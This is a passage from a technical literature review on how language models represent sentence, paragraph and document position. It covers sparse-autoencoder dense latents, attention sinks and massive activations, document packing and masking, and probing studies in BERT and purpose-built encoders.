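The SAE's design causes the split into two latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE whose latents can be negative, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis. According to Dorrell, the opposed pairs disappear in SAEs of this type.

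This leaves open whether the dense signals themselves are real. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat high-frequency latents as a defect. They argue that the average interpretability of an SAE's latents can mislead because it doesn't penalise SAEs whose most frequent latents are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues tested whether the training procedure creates dense latents. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, though it should have had them if the training procedure created them. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared as before. Both results held for dictionaries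 of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, whose number settled within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but weak evidence about sentence and paragraph latents, which mostly occur 15 or more layers earlier. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the predicted token. Another 20% raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the retraining at layer 5, where removing the dense subspace would have removed the position latents.

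Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, reached a similar conclusion about layer 12 of the same model. They added a linear channel limited to 24 dimensions beside the SAE, and the number of dense latents fell by up to 84%. Removing the component that the channel had absorbed raised the model's loss 7.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for removing the 24 directions of greatest variance. Much of the dense structure therefore fits into a few dimensions that the model depends on heavily. They didn't establish whether any of those dimensions encode position, and most of the sentence and paragraph latents are in earlier layers.

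### Do the latents follow sentences and paragraphs or something else?

The measured distances are sometimes wrong because full stops and newlines don't always match the real sentence and paragraph boundaries. An abbreviation resets the count in the middle of a sentence, a question mark ends a sentence without resetting it, and newlines also separate headings and list items. If a latent tracks true sentence position, these errors usually lower its measured correlation, so they are not a reason to doubt the latents that passed.

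A more serious problem is that the two distances are correlated with each other. A paragraph break usually comes right after a full stop, so in the first sentence of a paragraph both distances rise together. Suppose that every sentence has eight tokens and that a latent counts perfectly from the last full stop, without any information about paragraphs. Its correlation with the distance from the last newline depends on the length of the paragraphs:

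| Sentences per paragraph | Correlation of a perfect sentence counter with the distance from the newline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 |

In text with short paragraphs, a perfect sentence counter would also correlate highly with the distance from the last newline. Sun and colleagues saw that latents with a high correlation for full stops also had a high one for newlines. They plotted the two correlations against each other, which shows the overlap but does not remove it. A partial correlation would separate them better, since it measures the link with one distance while holding the other fixed. For the perfect sentence counter, the partial correlation for newlines would be zero.

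The best evidence for a separate paragraph signal is that latent 8680 kept its earlier pattern when Sun and colleagues inserted line breaks that only altered the formatting. A latent that measured the distance from the last newline would have reset at each inserted break, so the result rules out a simple newline counter, at least in the texts shown. They conclude that the direction follows real paragraph breaks and that the newline was only a stand-in. But the latent could instead be responding to changes of subject, which tend to come with new paragraphs. Such a latent would also not reset at breaks placed in the middle of a thought. Deleting the break between two paragraphs would help to separate these explanations.

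The latents may also not match the model's own directions. If the model stores sentence distance along a direction u and paragraph distance along another direction v, the SAE has to reconstruct both at every token. It can do so with latents along u and v or along two mixtures of them, such as u + v and u − v. The sparsity penalty normally favours the unmixed solution because that solution leaves more latents at zero. This advantage is small for signals that are present at every token, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so a dense latent may be a mixture.

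Latent 4341 behaves as if it combined distance from the start of the sentence with distance from the start of the paragraph. It is high at the start of every sentence and also strongly active on topic sentences, which often open a paragraph. A direction that combined the two distances would be highest where both are short, in the first words of a paragraph. But topic sentences also differ from other sentences in content, which could also explain the latent's activity on them. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, lists "topic sentences" separately from context position among the things that certain dense latents respond to.

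The same workshop paper reports that when SAEs were retrained from different random starting points, the dense latents spanned the same subspace, but the individual latents changed. A new SAE for layer 5 might therefore have no exact match for latent 4341, even if its dense latents together still carried sentence position. This makes the subspace safer to study than any single latent. A probe trained on the projections onto all of a layer's dense latents could show how precisely they together encode distance from the start of a sentence.

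The kinds of words in a sentence could also produce some of the correlation. English sentences often open with articles, pronouns and prepositions, and many early-layer dense latents in Gemma distinguish "meaningful" words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from the rest. Sun and colleagues report that latents from several of their classes also pass the test for meaningful words. An opening pronoun affects only a token or two, which would be too little to produce a correlation of 0.4 in long sentences. But Sun and colleagues didn't test the position latents on shuffled sentences, which contain the same words in a different order. If a latent still tracked the distance from the full stop in shuffled text, word type could not explain the correlation.

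All of this evidence is correlational. Sun and colleagues intervened on other dense latents, removing directions linked to the model's uncertainty and pushing the model along directions tied to the current topic, but they report no such test for the position latents. Their suggestion that the model needs the distance to predict a full stop is therefore a hypothesis. A direct test would remove the direction of latent 4341 at layer 5 and compare the probability of a full stop early and late in the sentence, with random directions as a control.

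### Dense features for sentence ends in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson looked at dense features in a much larger dictionary, from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. An SAE reconstructs its input, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of the model's feed-forward layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and later ones.

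Chen and Batson examined the ten features that were active on the most tokens and found a plausible interpretation for six. Five of these are:

| Rank by density | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Content words |
| 2 | Places where the sentence is unlikely to end |
| 5 | Newlines |
| 8 | Commas |
| 9 | Possible ends of sentences or clauses |

The researchers had not expected to find interpretable dense features in a dictionary of 30 million features, because a broad feature could have split into many narrow ones. They suspect that the features that remain dense all have some interpretable role. They present the work as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting.

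None of the five tracks the distance from the start of a sentence. The features for newlines and commas respond to the punctuation itself. The features ranked second and ninth concern whether the sentence could end at the current token, which depends more on grammar than on length. "Two boats stayed behind" could end after its third token, but "By evening the harbour was empty" can't end until its sixth. Of the possible signals listed, these two features are closest to "distance still to go", though they seem to indicate only whether that distance could be zero.

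This is consistent with the findings in Gemma. Ten features are a tiny part of the dictionary, the models differ, and the transcoder represents what the feed-forward layers compute. An attention head could write the distance from a full stop into the residual stream, where an SAE would find it, even if no transcoder feature represented it. Chen and Batson compared their list with the dense latents in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and found a clear counterpart only for the content-word feature.

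The transcoder features don't form opposed pairs. The output directions of "unlikely to end" and "possible end" have a cosine similarity of only −0.14, and the features for content words, newlines and commas have similarities of about 0.5 with one another. Chen and Batson attribute this to a difference between SAEs and transcoders. An SAE has to reproduce both the high and the low values along a dense direction, so it needs a latent for each side. A transcoder has to reproduce the model's response to its input, and opposite inputs need not produce opposite responses. For instance, the model might raise the probability of a full stop at a possible end and the probability of nouns in the middle of a phrase, which are different changes but not opposite ones.

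### Evidence from other models and SAEs

Of the three kinds of position latent in Gemma, only context tracking has clear support from another model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found the same two densest latents in several SAEs trained with different settings on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger towards the end of the context. The other is active on about 35% and grows stronger towards the beginning, except on the first token. Their presence in every SAE suggests that not all individual dense latents are unstable.

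Density alone is poor evidence that a latent tracks distance. The third densest latent in GPT-2 is active on about 30% of tokens, but its only clear function is to mark the first token of the context, where its value is between about 14.6 and 14.8. The rest of its activity consists of much smaller values at later tokens. These have no evident meaning, and the paper conjectures that they are interference from other directions.

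As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the sentence and paragraph latents in another model. The nearest later result, in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), concerns markers. The paper introduces an SAE that needs fewer parameters than an ordinary one and compares the features of the two. Both SAEs have a feature that responds mainly to full stops and newlines, which the paper calls an end-of-sentence detector. Both also have a feature that the paper describes as active at the start of sentences, on varied tokens such as "In", "package" and the number sign.

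The description of this second feature may be too broad. The paper classifies it as positional because its activations are concentrated at a few positions. If those positions are token indices in the context, the feature would mark the first token of the context rather than sentence starts in general, which can fall at almost any index. In examples such as "Every industry has its", the first token of the context is also the first word of a sentence.

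## How do models mark the start of a document and the boundary between articles?

A feature that seems to mark the start of a sentence or document may instead mark the start of the context. The first position of the context, the BOS token and the true start of an article can fall on the same token or on neighbouring ones. They do in most experiments, because researchers give the model a single text from its beginning with a BOS token in front, but in training they are usually far apart.

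Suppose that a training context opens partway through the ferry text, at "Rain", and that an unrelated article beginning "The council" follows:

| Token | Index in the context | First position of the context | Boundary token | Start of an article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| End-of-document token | 19 | No | Yes | No |
| The | 20 | No | No | Yes |

A feature would mark the start of an article only if it were active at token 20 and inactive at token 1. The mutual-information test for position neurons would miss such a feature because articles can start at any index.

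### How several articles end up in one context

Documents differ in length, but training is most efficient on sequences of equal length. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, describe the usual solution, called packing. Developers join all the documents into one long stream, with boundary tokens between them, and cut the stream into chunks of C tokens. A chunk can therefore begin with any token of a document. The loss for one chunk, before averaging, is

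L = −Σ_{t=2}^{C} log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The training loss starts at the second token, so the model never has to predict the first. Because the loss includes the end-of-document token, training pushes the model to learn when texts end. The model then has to predict the first word of the next article, which may be unrelated to the previous one. The end-of-document token is the clearest evidence that the earlier text is no longer useful for prediction.

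Special tokens vary between models. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) notes that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 put a BOS token before the text, while GPT-2 has none, so the paper used GPT-2's end-of-text token instead. In GPT-2 studies of this kind, one token represents both the end of a document and the start of a context. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes training data with two boundary tokens, one after every chunk of a document and another after the whole document, so a model trained on this data can distinguish the two kinds of boundary by their tokens alone.

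Under an ordinary causal mask, tokens in one article can attend to earlier articles in the same context. Many developers now prevent this with a document mask, which sets the attention weight between tokens of different documents to zero. The recipe in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 16K-token contexts with one end-of-document token after each document. It also restarts the position indices at each boundary and leaves the first token of each new document out of the loss.

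Masking usually helps a little. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), adding the mask to ordinary packing lowered perplexity from 9.64 to 9.53, a drop in loss of about 0.011 nats per token. Reading comprehension rose from 46.7% to 47.9%, but the summarisation score fell from 12.16 to 11.79. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean and English model, gives an average benchmark score of 44.48% with the mask and 43.38% without it.

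Whether masking attention between documents helps depends on whether neighbouring documents are related. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that masking was best for ordinary training data, but that attention between documents helped when their contents were connected. Trillion 7B's developers allow attention between documents in different languages for the same reason (*Trillion 7B Technical Report*, 2025). Attention between documents can also slow learning. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), packed training needed more documents to converge, and blocking attention between documents removed the difference.

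These results provide little evidence about how well an unmasked model separates two articles. In *Fewer Truncations*, for example, each validation sequence contained text from only one document, so the model had no earlier article to ignore during the test. The lower perplexity therefore shows only that masking improved what the model learned.

### Why the first token of a context stands out

The causal mask leaves the first token nothing to attend to but itself. Its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so the formula for a head's output reduces to

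h_1 = W_O W_V x_1

This is the same linear map for every text, whereas at later tokens the head mixes in values from other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the consequences in Llama and Qwen models. The fixed map turns the first token's vector towards a particular direction s, and an early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies anything along that direction. In a few coordinates k, the layer's output is approximately

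output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the layer's normalised input and λ_k is a very large constant. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers. The large values then stay in the residual stream until the second-to-last layer adds values of the opposite sign.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The largest in Llama 2 7B has a magnitude of about 2,600, while the model's median activation magnitude is about 0.2.

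Before each attention part, the model divides every token's vector by its length and rescales it. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has two massive values, 2,600 and 1,500, and the rest are about 0.2. Normalisation reduces its length from about 3,000 to 64 (the square root of 4,096), so every number shrinks by a factor of about 47. The massive values become 55 and 32, and the rest become about 0.004. Without the massive values, the numbers near 0.2 would have become about 1. Normalisation therefore removes nearly everything specific to the first token and leaves almost the same vector for every text.

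The first token's key vectors are then nearly constant too. In many heads, the queries of later tokens point in a similar direction to this key, so the first token gets a high attention score regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Gu and colleagues measured sinks by the share of heads in which the first token's average attention weight exceeds 0.3. Their results for 64-token inputs were:

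| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The effect hardly depends on the text, since random tokens also produce it. Gu and colleagues found it even in Pythia-14M, so it doesn't require a large model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary token at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98.4% of the tokens developed massive activations there.

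The last column of the table helps to show what the RoPE models detect. If every token is the same, averaging over the tokens so far returns the value of a single token. All the tokens therefore go through the same computation as the first and develop massive activations, and attention spreads over them. This means Mistral and Llama detect a token whose attention output contains only its own value, which in normal text is almost always the first token, rather than detecting index 1 itself. GPT-2 XL can still distinguish the first of many identical tokens because each index has its own position vector.

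Massive activations are essential to the models that have them. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive values in Llama 2 7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they instead replaced the values with their averages over many texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The activations therefore act as a fixed start marker, and their exact values carry no necessary information about the text.

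### First position or BOS token?

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated the effect of the token from that of its position in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters and varied the use of the BOS token. The table gives the average attention weight on the first position for GPT-2, and the share of heads with an attention sink there for the other models.

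| Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.563 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 | Zero the first token's embedding | 0.563 | 0.561 |
| 120M, trained with BOS always first | Remove BOS | 90.8% | 0.05% |
| 120M, trained with only end-of-document tokens | Remove the boundary token placed in front | 65.1% | 65.2% |

In GPT-2, the attention sink comes from the position vector and hardly depends on the token. In a model trained with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token always at the front, the sink depends on that token, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The remaining 120M model forms a sink on whichever token comes first.

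These signals mark the edge of the context, not the start of an article. For GPT-2 and the last model, that edge was often in the middle of an article during training. The model trained with a fixed BOS token also had it at the start of every context, whatever text followed.

A probe for document-start features may succeed on the first token just by detecting the massive activations there. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* excluded the BOS position from its correlations and never removed features there, because removing them would mainly measure damage to the sink.

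Training can also move the sink away from the first position. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters on chunks whose first token had been replaced with a random one, and the sink stayed at the first position. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved mostly to the second. When they put a fixed token at the second or third position of every chunk, the sink moved to that token.

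In models where each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the attention sink appears on the first token of the whole context, not on the earliest token in each window. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* attributes this to the shape of the attention mask. Over many layers, information from the first token can reach every later token through the tokens in between, so repeated attention favours it. The earliest token in a window doesn't have this advantage, and has itself received information from tokens outside the window.

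### Why models learn attention sinks

One explanation for why heads attend to the first token is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful to copy. The first token has a small value vector, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to the BOS token otherwise.

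Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which weights each token independently. At one billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. When they made the sigmoid weights add up to 1 in a smaller model, sinks returned.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result about a simplified task in which the model must output zero until a trigger token appears. Under the paper's assumptions, no mixture of the ordinary tokens' values is close to zero, so the model can approach the right answer only by attending to the BOS token. If the worst-case error is η, the attention weight on BOS at every non-trigger token is at least 1 − Cη, where C is a constant.

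Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop a model from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. Each attention layer makes the token vectors more alike, and the effect grows with depth and context length. Attention to a sink leaves the vectors nearly unchanged, so deep models and models trained on long contexts should need it most. Their 120M-parameter models had almost no sinks when trained on 128-token contexts and many when trained on longer ones. Across the Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads that give the BOS token an average weight above 0.8 rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The Llama comparison can't isolate depth because the models differ in other ways, but the controlled training runs support the prediction about context length.

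Researchers agree less about whether massive activations cause sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that sinks consistently appear only in the layers after massive activations begin, and concludes that sinks result from the nearly constant vector at the first token, not from the softmax. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalisation to test whether sinks need massive activations. One variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the sink measure fell only from 46% to 42%. Another reduced the largest activation to 153, and the sink measure rose to 61%. Massive activations may produce the sink in existing Llama models, but models can learn sinks without them.

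The first-token effect is also not universal. Some recent models multiply each attention output by a learned gate, which can shrink a head's output to near zero without a sink. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which gating reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and note that Qwen3-Next uses this design. Their own gated version of Pythia-2.8B gave the first token about one-thirteenth as much attention as the ungated version. Findings about the first token in Llama 2 may therefore not apply to gated models.

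### Can a full stop or newline take the same role?

In some models it can. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by where massive activations appear:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, several delimiters and some words such as "and" or "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

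In Llama 2 7B, this appears on only one full stop or newline in the whole context, so even there it does not mark sentence ends. In Mixtral, the affected tokens are mostly near the beginning of a 4,096-token input. The pattern also differs between Llama 2 models that share a design and a tokenizer, so it seems to depend on size and training.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how a delimiter can behave like the first token. The normalisation before attention multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The embeddings of full stops and newlines happen to align with these factors, so their normalised vectors are unusually large, and in several early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves. A full stop that attends only to itself goes through nearly the same fixed map as the first token, and the same feed-forward layer amplifies it. This process doesn't depend on anything else a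 paragraph break stores about the text.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found no unusually large activations for boundary tokens as a group. In the coordinates that hold massive activations, their median magnitude was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content words, and there was no separate cluster of boundary tokens with high values. Both measures could miss an effect limited to the first full stop in a context, as in Llama 2 7B, but the result is evidence against the idea that every sentence boundary is a small attention sink.

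The evidence is stronger for end-of-document tokens. Kim and colleagues replaced one token in ordinary text with an end-of-document token and gave the text to a version of Pythia-410M. The inserted token became the strongest sink, ahead of the first position, in 88% of cases when it was a quarter of the way through the text, 91% at the halfway point and 95% at three-quarters. In models trained with this token at real document boundaries, the token also accounted for 58% of the strong sinks outside the first position.

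A sink at a separator could also help keep two documents apart. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a small transformer in which every token after the separator attends to it and copies a "tag" from it. The next layer uses the tag to average only over tokens after the separator. Every token in the second segment would carry the tag, so it would show which side of the boundary a token is on, but not the token's position within the segment. The construction proves that a transformer can do this, but not that trained language models separate articles this way.

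### Latents for document starts

The clearest signals that SAEs have found in GPT-2 small are the late-context, early-context and first-position latents described earlier, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The researchers trained these SAEs on contexts of only 64 tokens, so "late" means near the sixtieth token, not near the end of an article. The early-context and late-context signals may also be present on more tokens than the latents' firing rates suggest, because the SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest latents at each token, which probably cuts off weaker values.

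The first-position latent reflects the massive activations. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as at other positions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the SAEs reconstruct this vector with a small relative error, but that replacing the vector with its reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. This is possibly because most of the vector is the same for every token, so an SAE can have a low relative error even if it loses the small part that describes the token.

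Some latents respond to the boundary token itself. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to preserve the activations' effect on later layers and the output. One group of similar latents, mostly active on GPT-2's end-of-text token and sometimes on newlines, contained two latents from the ordinary SAE and 48 from the other kind. The vector at this token may therefore contain several distinctions that matter later in the model, although the paper doesn't identify them.

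For Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, lists several with labels that mention document starts:

| Layer | Label | Share of tokens on which it is active | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The beginning of a document or a new section | 0.290% | 345 tokens |
| 13 | The start of a document or paragraph | 0.248% | 403 tokens |
| 16 | The start of a document or section | 0.109% | 917 tokens |
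| 20 | The beginning of a document | 0.001% | 100,000 tokens |

These latents are all sparse, as one would expect of start markers. But a language model wrote the labels, and Neuronpedia shows no example texts for any of the four that readers could use to check the labels. The layer 16 latent also has a second label, "Appearing before questions or statements", which suggests something different.

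The firing rates alone don't show what the latents detect. A latent active only on the first token of each 1,024-token context would fire on 0.098% of tokens, close to the rate of the layer 16 latent. The layer 20 latent fires too rarely to respond to document starts in general, unless documents average 100,000 tokens.

The output tokens that a latent makes more likely can sometimes confirm its label, but here they mostly don't. For the layer 12 latent, Neuronpedia lists "LGBTQ", "empowering" and "transformative", which share a theme but have no special connection with beginnings. Its lists for layers 13 and 16 mix programming terms, rare names and fragments in several languages. Its list for layer 20 includes a double slash and the HTML tags for bold text, which could open a computer program or a web page, but the rest of the list has no clear pattern. A researcher could test the labels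 by placing the same article at different depths in a packed context and checking whether each latent is active at the article's first words.

### Do activations reset when a new article begins?

In a model that uses RoPE and a document mask, position signals reset completely at the start of each article. The mask stops tokens from attending to earlier articles, RoPE depends only on differences between indices, and the feed-forward layers process each token separately, so the activations are the same as if the article stood alone. The 1/t signal from the causal mask also starts again, because the softmax sums over only the current article's tokens. Developers don't have to restart the position indices, and *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) keeps them running across the boundary. A model with learned position vectors would need both the document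 mask and restarted indices.

If a developer uses the mask only in training, this reset does not happen when a user puts two articles into one prompt. The model can then attend from the second article to the first, and any reset has to come from what the model has learned.

Researchers have published few direct tests of such a learned reset. The closest is by Vegeto (2026), in *Right Reset*, who compared a model's activations on the same words with and without everything that came before them. For a possible boundary b, the score is the average cosine similarity

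R(b) = mean over q of cos(h_{b+q}, h̃_q)

where h_{b+q} is the activation at the q-th token after the boundary in the full text and h̃_q is the activation at the same token when the earlier text is missing. Vegeto used the 24 tokens after the boundary, leaving out the first, at a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model. A score of 1 would mean that removing the earlier text doesn't change the direction of the activations.

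Vegeto joined three to six short records on similar subjects with single spaces, so no punctuation or special token marked the boundaries. Choosing boundaries by a score of how much Qwen3-4B's activations depend on earlier text recovered 47.7% of the records as clean units, compared with 25.9% for a method based on changes of meaning. The activations therefore tend to depend less on earlier text at the start of a new record than elsewhere, even without a boundary token.

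This falls short of showing a reset. The score only ranks places in a text, and a record's opening words may need less context than words in the middle of a sentence. On Wikipedia articles with their usual structure, the method found section boundaries no better than the comparison method. Vegeto also didn't test end-of-document tokens or measure any position signal.

Kim and colleagues inserted end-of-document tokens and showed that the main attention sink moves to them, but the text on both sides came from the same passage. No published experiment appears to have tracked the early-context and late-context latents, or the distance signals for sentences and paragraphs, across a marked boundary between two articles. It is unknown whether these signals reset when a new article begins in models without a document mask.

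## Can a probe read sentence and paragraph position, and does it last to the final layer?

A sparse autoencoder may not produce a latent for the number of the current sentence, but with a probe, researchers can look for that number directly and compare how well they can read it at each layer. The earliest work of this kind used BERT and similar encoders, which read text in both directions. BERT learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

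### Sentence order and word order in BERT

Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019), in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, introduced DiscoEval, a set of tests for vectors that represent whole sentences. For its sentence-position task they took five consecutive sentences, moved one of them to the front, and trained a classifier to predict where it had come from. The encoder turned each sentence into a vector separately. A logistic regression then received

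[x₁, x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₄, x₁ − x₅]

where x₁ is the vector of the sentence now at the front and x₂ to x₅ are the vectors of the others. Guessing gives 20%. The human scores come from one English speaker who answered 50 examples of each kind.

| Source of the five sentences | BERT-Large | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions of Wikipedia articles | 50.7% | 84% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 47.3% | 76% |
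| Short everyday stories | 63.4% | 94% |

These scores measure content, because the encoder processed each sentence alone and its vector couldn't record how many sentences had come before. The vector could only show that a sentence resembled a typical opening or ending. That resemblance was enough to produce much of the accuracy, since a simpler encoder scored 43.2% from the moved sentence alone and 47.3% when it also had the other four. Chen and colleagues also trained that encoder to predict the sentence's number in its paragraph and the paragraph's number in the article, but accuracy rose only to 48.4%. A training objective closer to the test helped more. *SLM* (2020) trained an encoder to put shuffled sentences back in order and scored 12.7 points above the previous best model.

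Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, probed BERT-Base for the position of a word in its sentence. They gave the model single newspaper sentences of 10 to 30 tokens and trained linear classifiers to pick out the nth token, for n from 2 to 9. Accuracy was nearly perfect in the first three layers but fell sharply from the fourth of the 12 layers, especially for tokens later in the sentence. With one sentence per input, however, a token's place in the sentence is the same as its index in the context, so the classifiers could succeed by reading BERT's learned position vectors. The classifiers did far worse when Lin and colleagues left those vectors out of the input. They suspect that accuracy is higher for early tokens partly because only a few kinds of word tend to open a sentence.

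### An encoder with a separate position stream

To separate structural from absolute position, the input has to contain several sentences. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, did this with four encoders that they trained from scratch. Each had six layers with six attention heads, learned to fill in masked words from about 22 billion tokens of web text, and accepted up to 512 tokens. They differed in how they received token order:

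| Scheme | How position enters | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Rotations inside attention | 720 |
| Distance bias | A learned value for each range of distances, added to the attention score | 720 |
| Added vectors | A learned vector for each index, added to the token vector | 720 |
| Separate stream | A learned vector for each index, kept apart from the token vector, plus the distance bias | 720 + 48 |

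In the fourth encoder, each token has a semantic vector of 720 numbers and a position vector of 48. Leaving aside the special tokens at the two ends, the attention score between tokens i and j is

l_ij = (q_i^sem · k_j^sem)/√d + (q_i^pos · k_j^pos)/√d + b(i − j)

where d is the size of the query and key vectors and b is the distance bias. The head uses the resulting weights to copy semantic content into the semantic stream and position content into the position stream. The feed-forward part reads both streams together and writes to each one separately, so only there can content directly change a token's position vector. The final prediction uses the semantic stream alone.

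The model needed fewer than its 48 position numbers, since two directions account for 94.1% of the variance in its learned position vectors, compared with 23.4% in the encoder with added vectors. The vectors change in slow waves along both directions, like the position curve Song and Zhong found in GPT-2, although that curve occupied about 11 dimensions.

In later layers, the position stream reflects the text as well as the index. When Lequeu and colleagues plotted the position vectors of a long document, tokens from the same sentence formed clusters, and the clusters moved further apart with depth. The attention pattern computed from these vectors fell into blocks that matched sentences and paragraphs. Neither the clusters nor the blocks appeared when they trained a version in which each stream had its own feed-forward part instead of a shared one. In that version, a newline, for instance,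 could not change the position vector at its own token, so there was no change for attention to carry to neighbouring tokens.

Most heads used this information. The researchers removed one term of the attention score at a time and measured how much each head's weights changed. Only nine of the 36 heads depended mainly on the semantic term. The other 27 were strongly affected by the position stream, and none relied mainly on the distance bias.

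### What the three probes recovered

Lequeu and colleagues then trained linear probes on Wikipedia text, which they had joined into 500 documents of 512 tokens each. They used 400 documents for training and 100 for testing. The probes were ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights, and had three targets:

- absolute position, the token's index divided by 512;
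- segment index, which rises by one at each newline or sentence-ending punctuation mark;
- progress within the segment, which runs from 0 at its first token to 1 at its last.

In "Two boats stayed behind.", for example, "stayed" is the third of five tokens and has a progress of 0.5. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Each cell below gives R² for absolute position and then for segment index.

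| Encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Distance bias | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Added vectors | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Separate stream, whole vector | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.88 | – |
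| Its position part | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.85 | – |
| Its semantic part | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.18 |

The dashes mark the last layer's position stream, which the final prediction doesn't use. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that only encoders with lasting absolute position vectors reliably represent document structure, and that models with RoPE or the distance bias represent it weakly.

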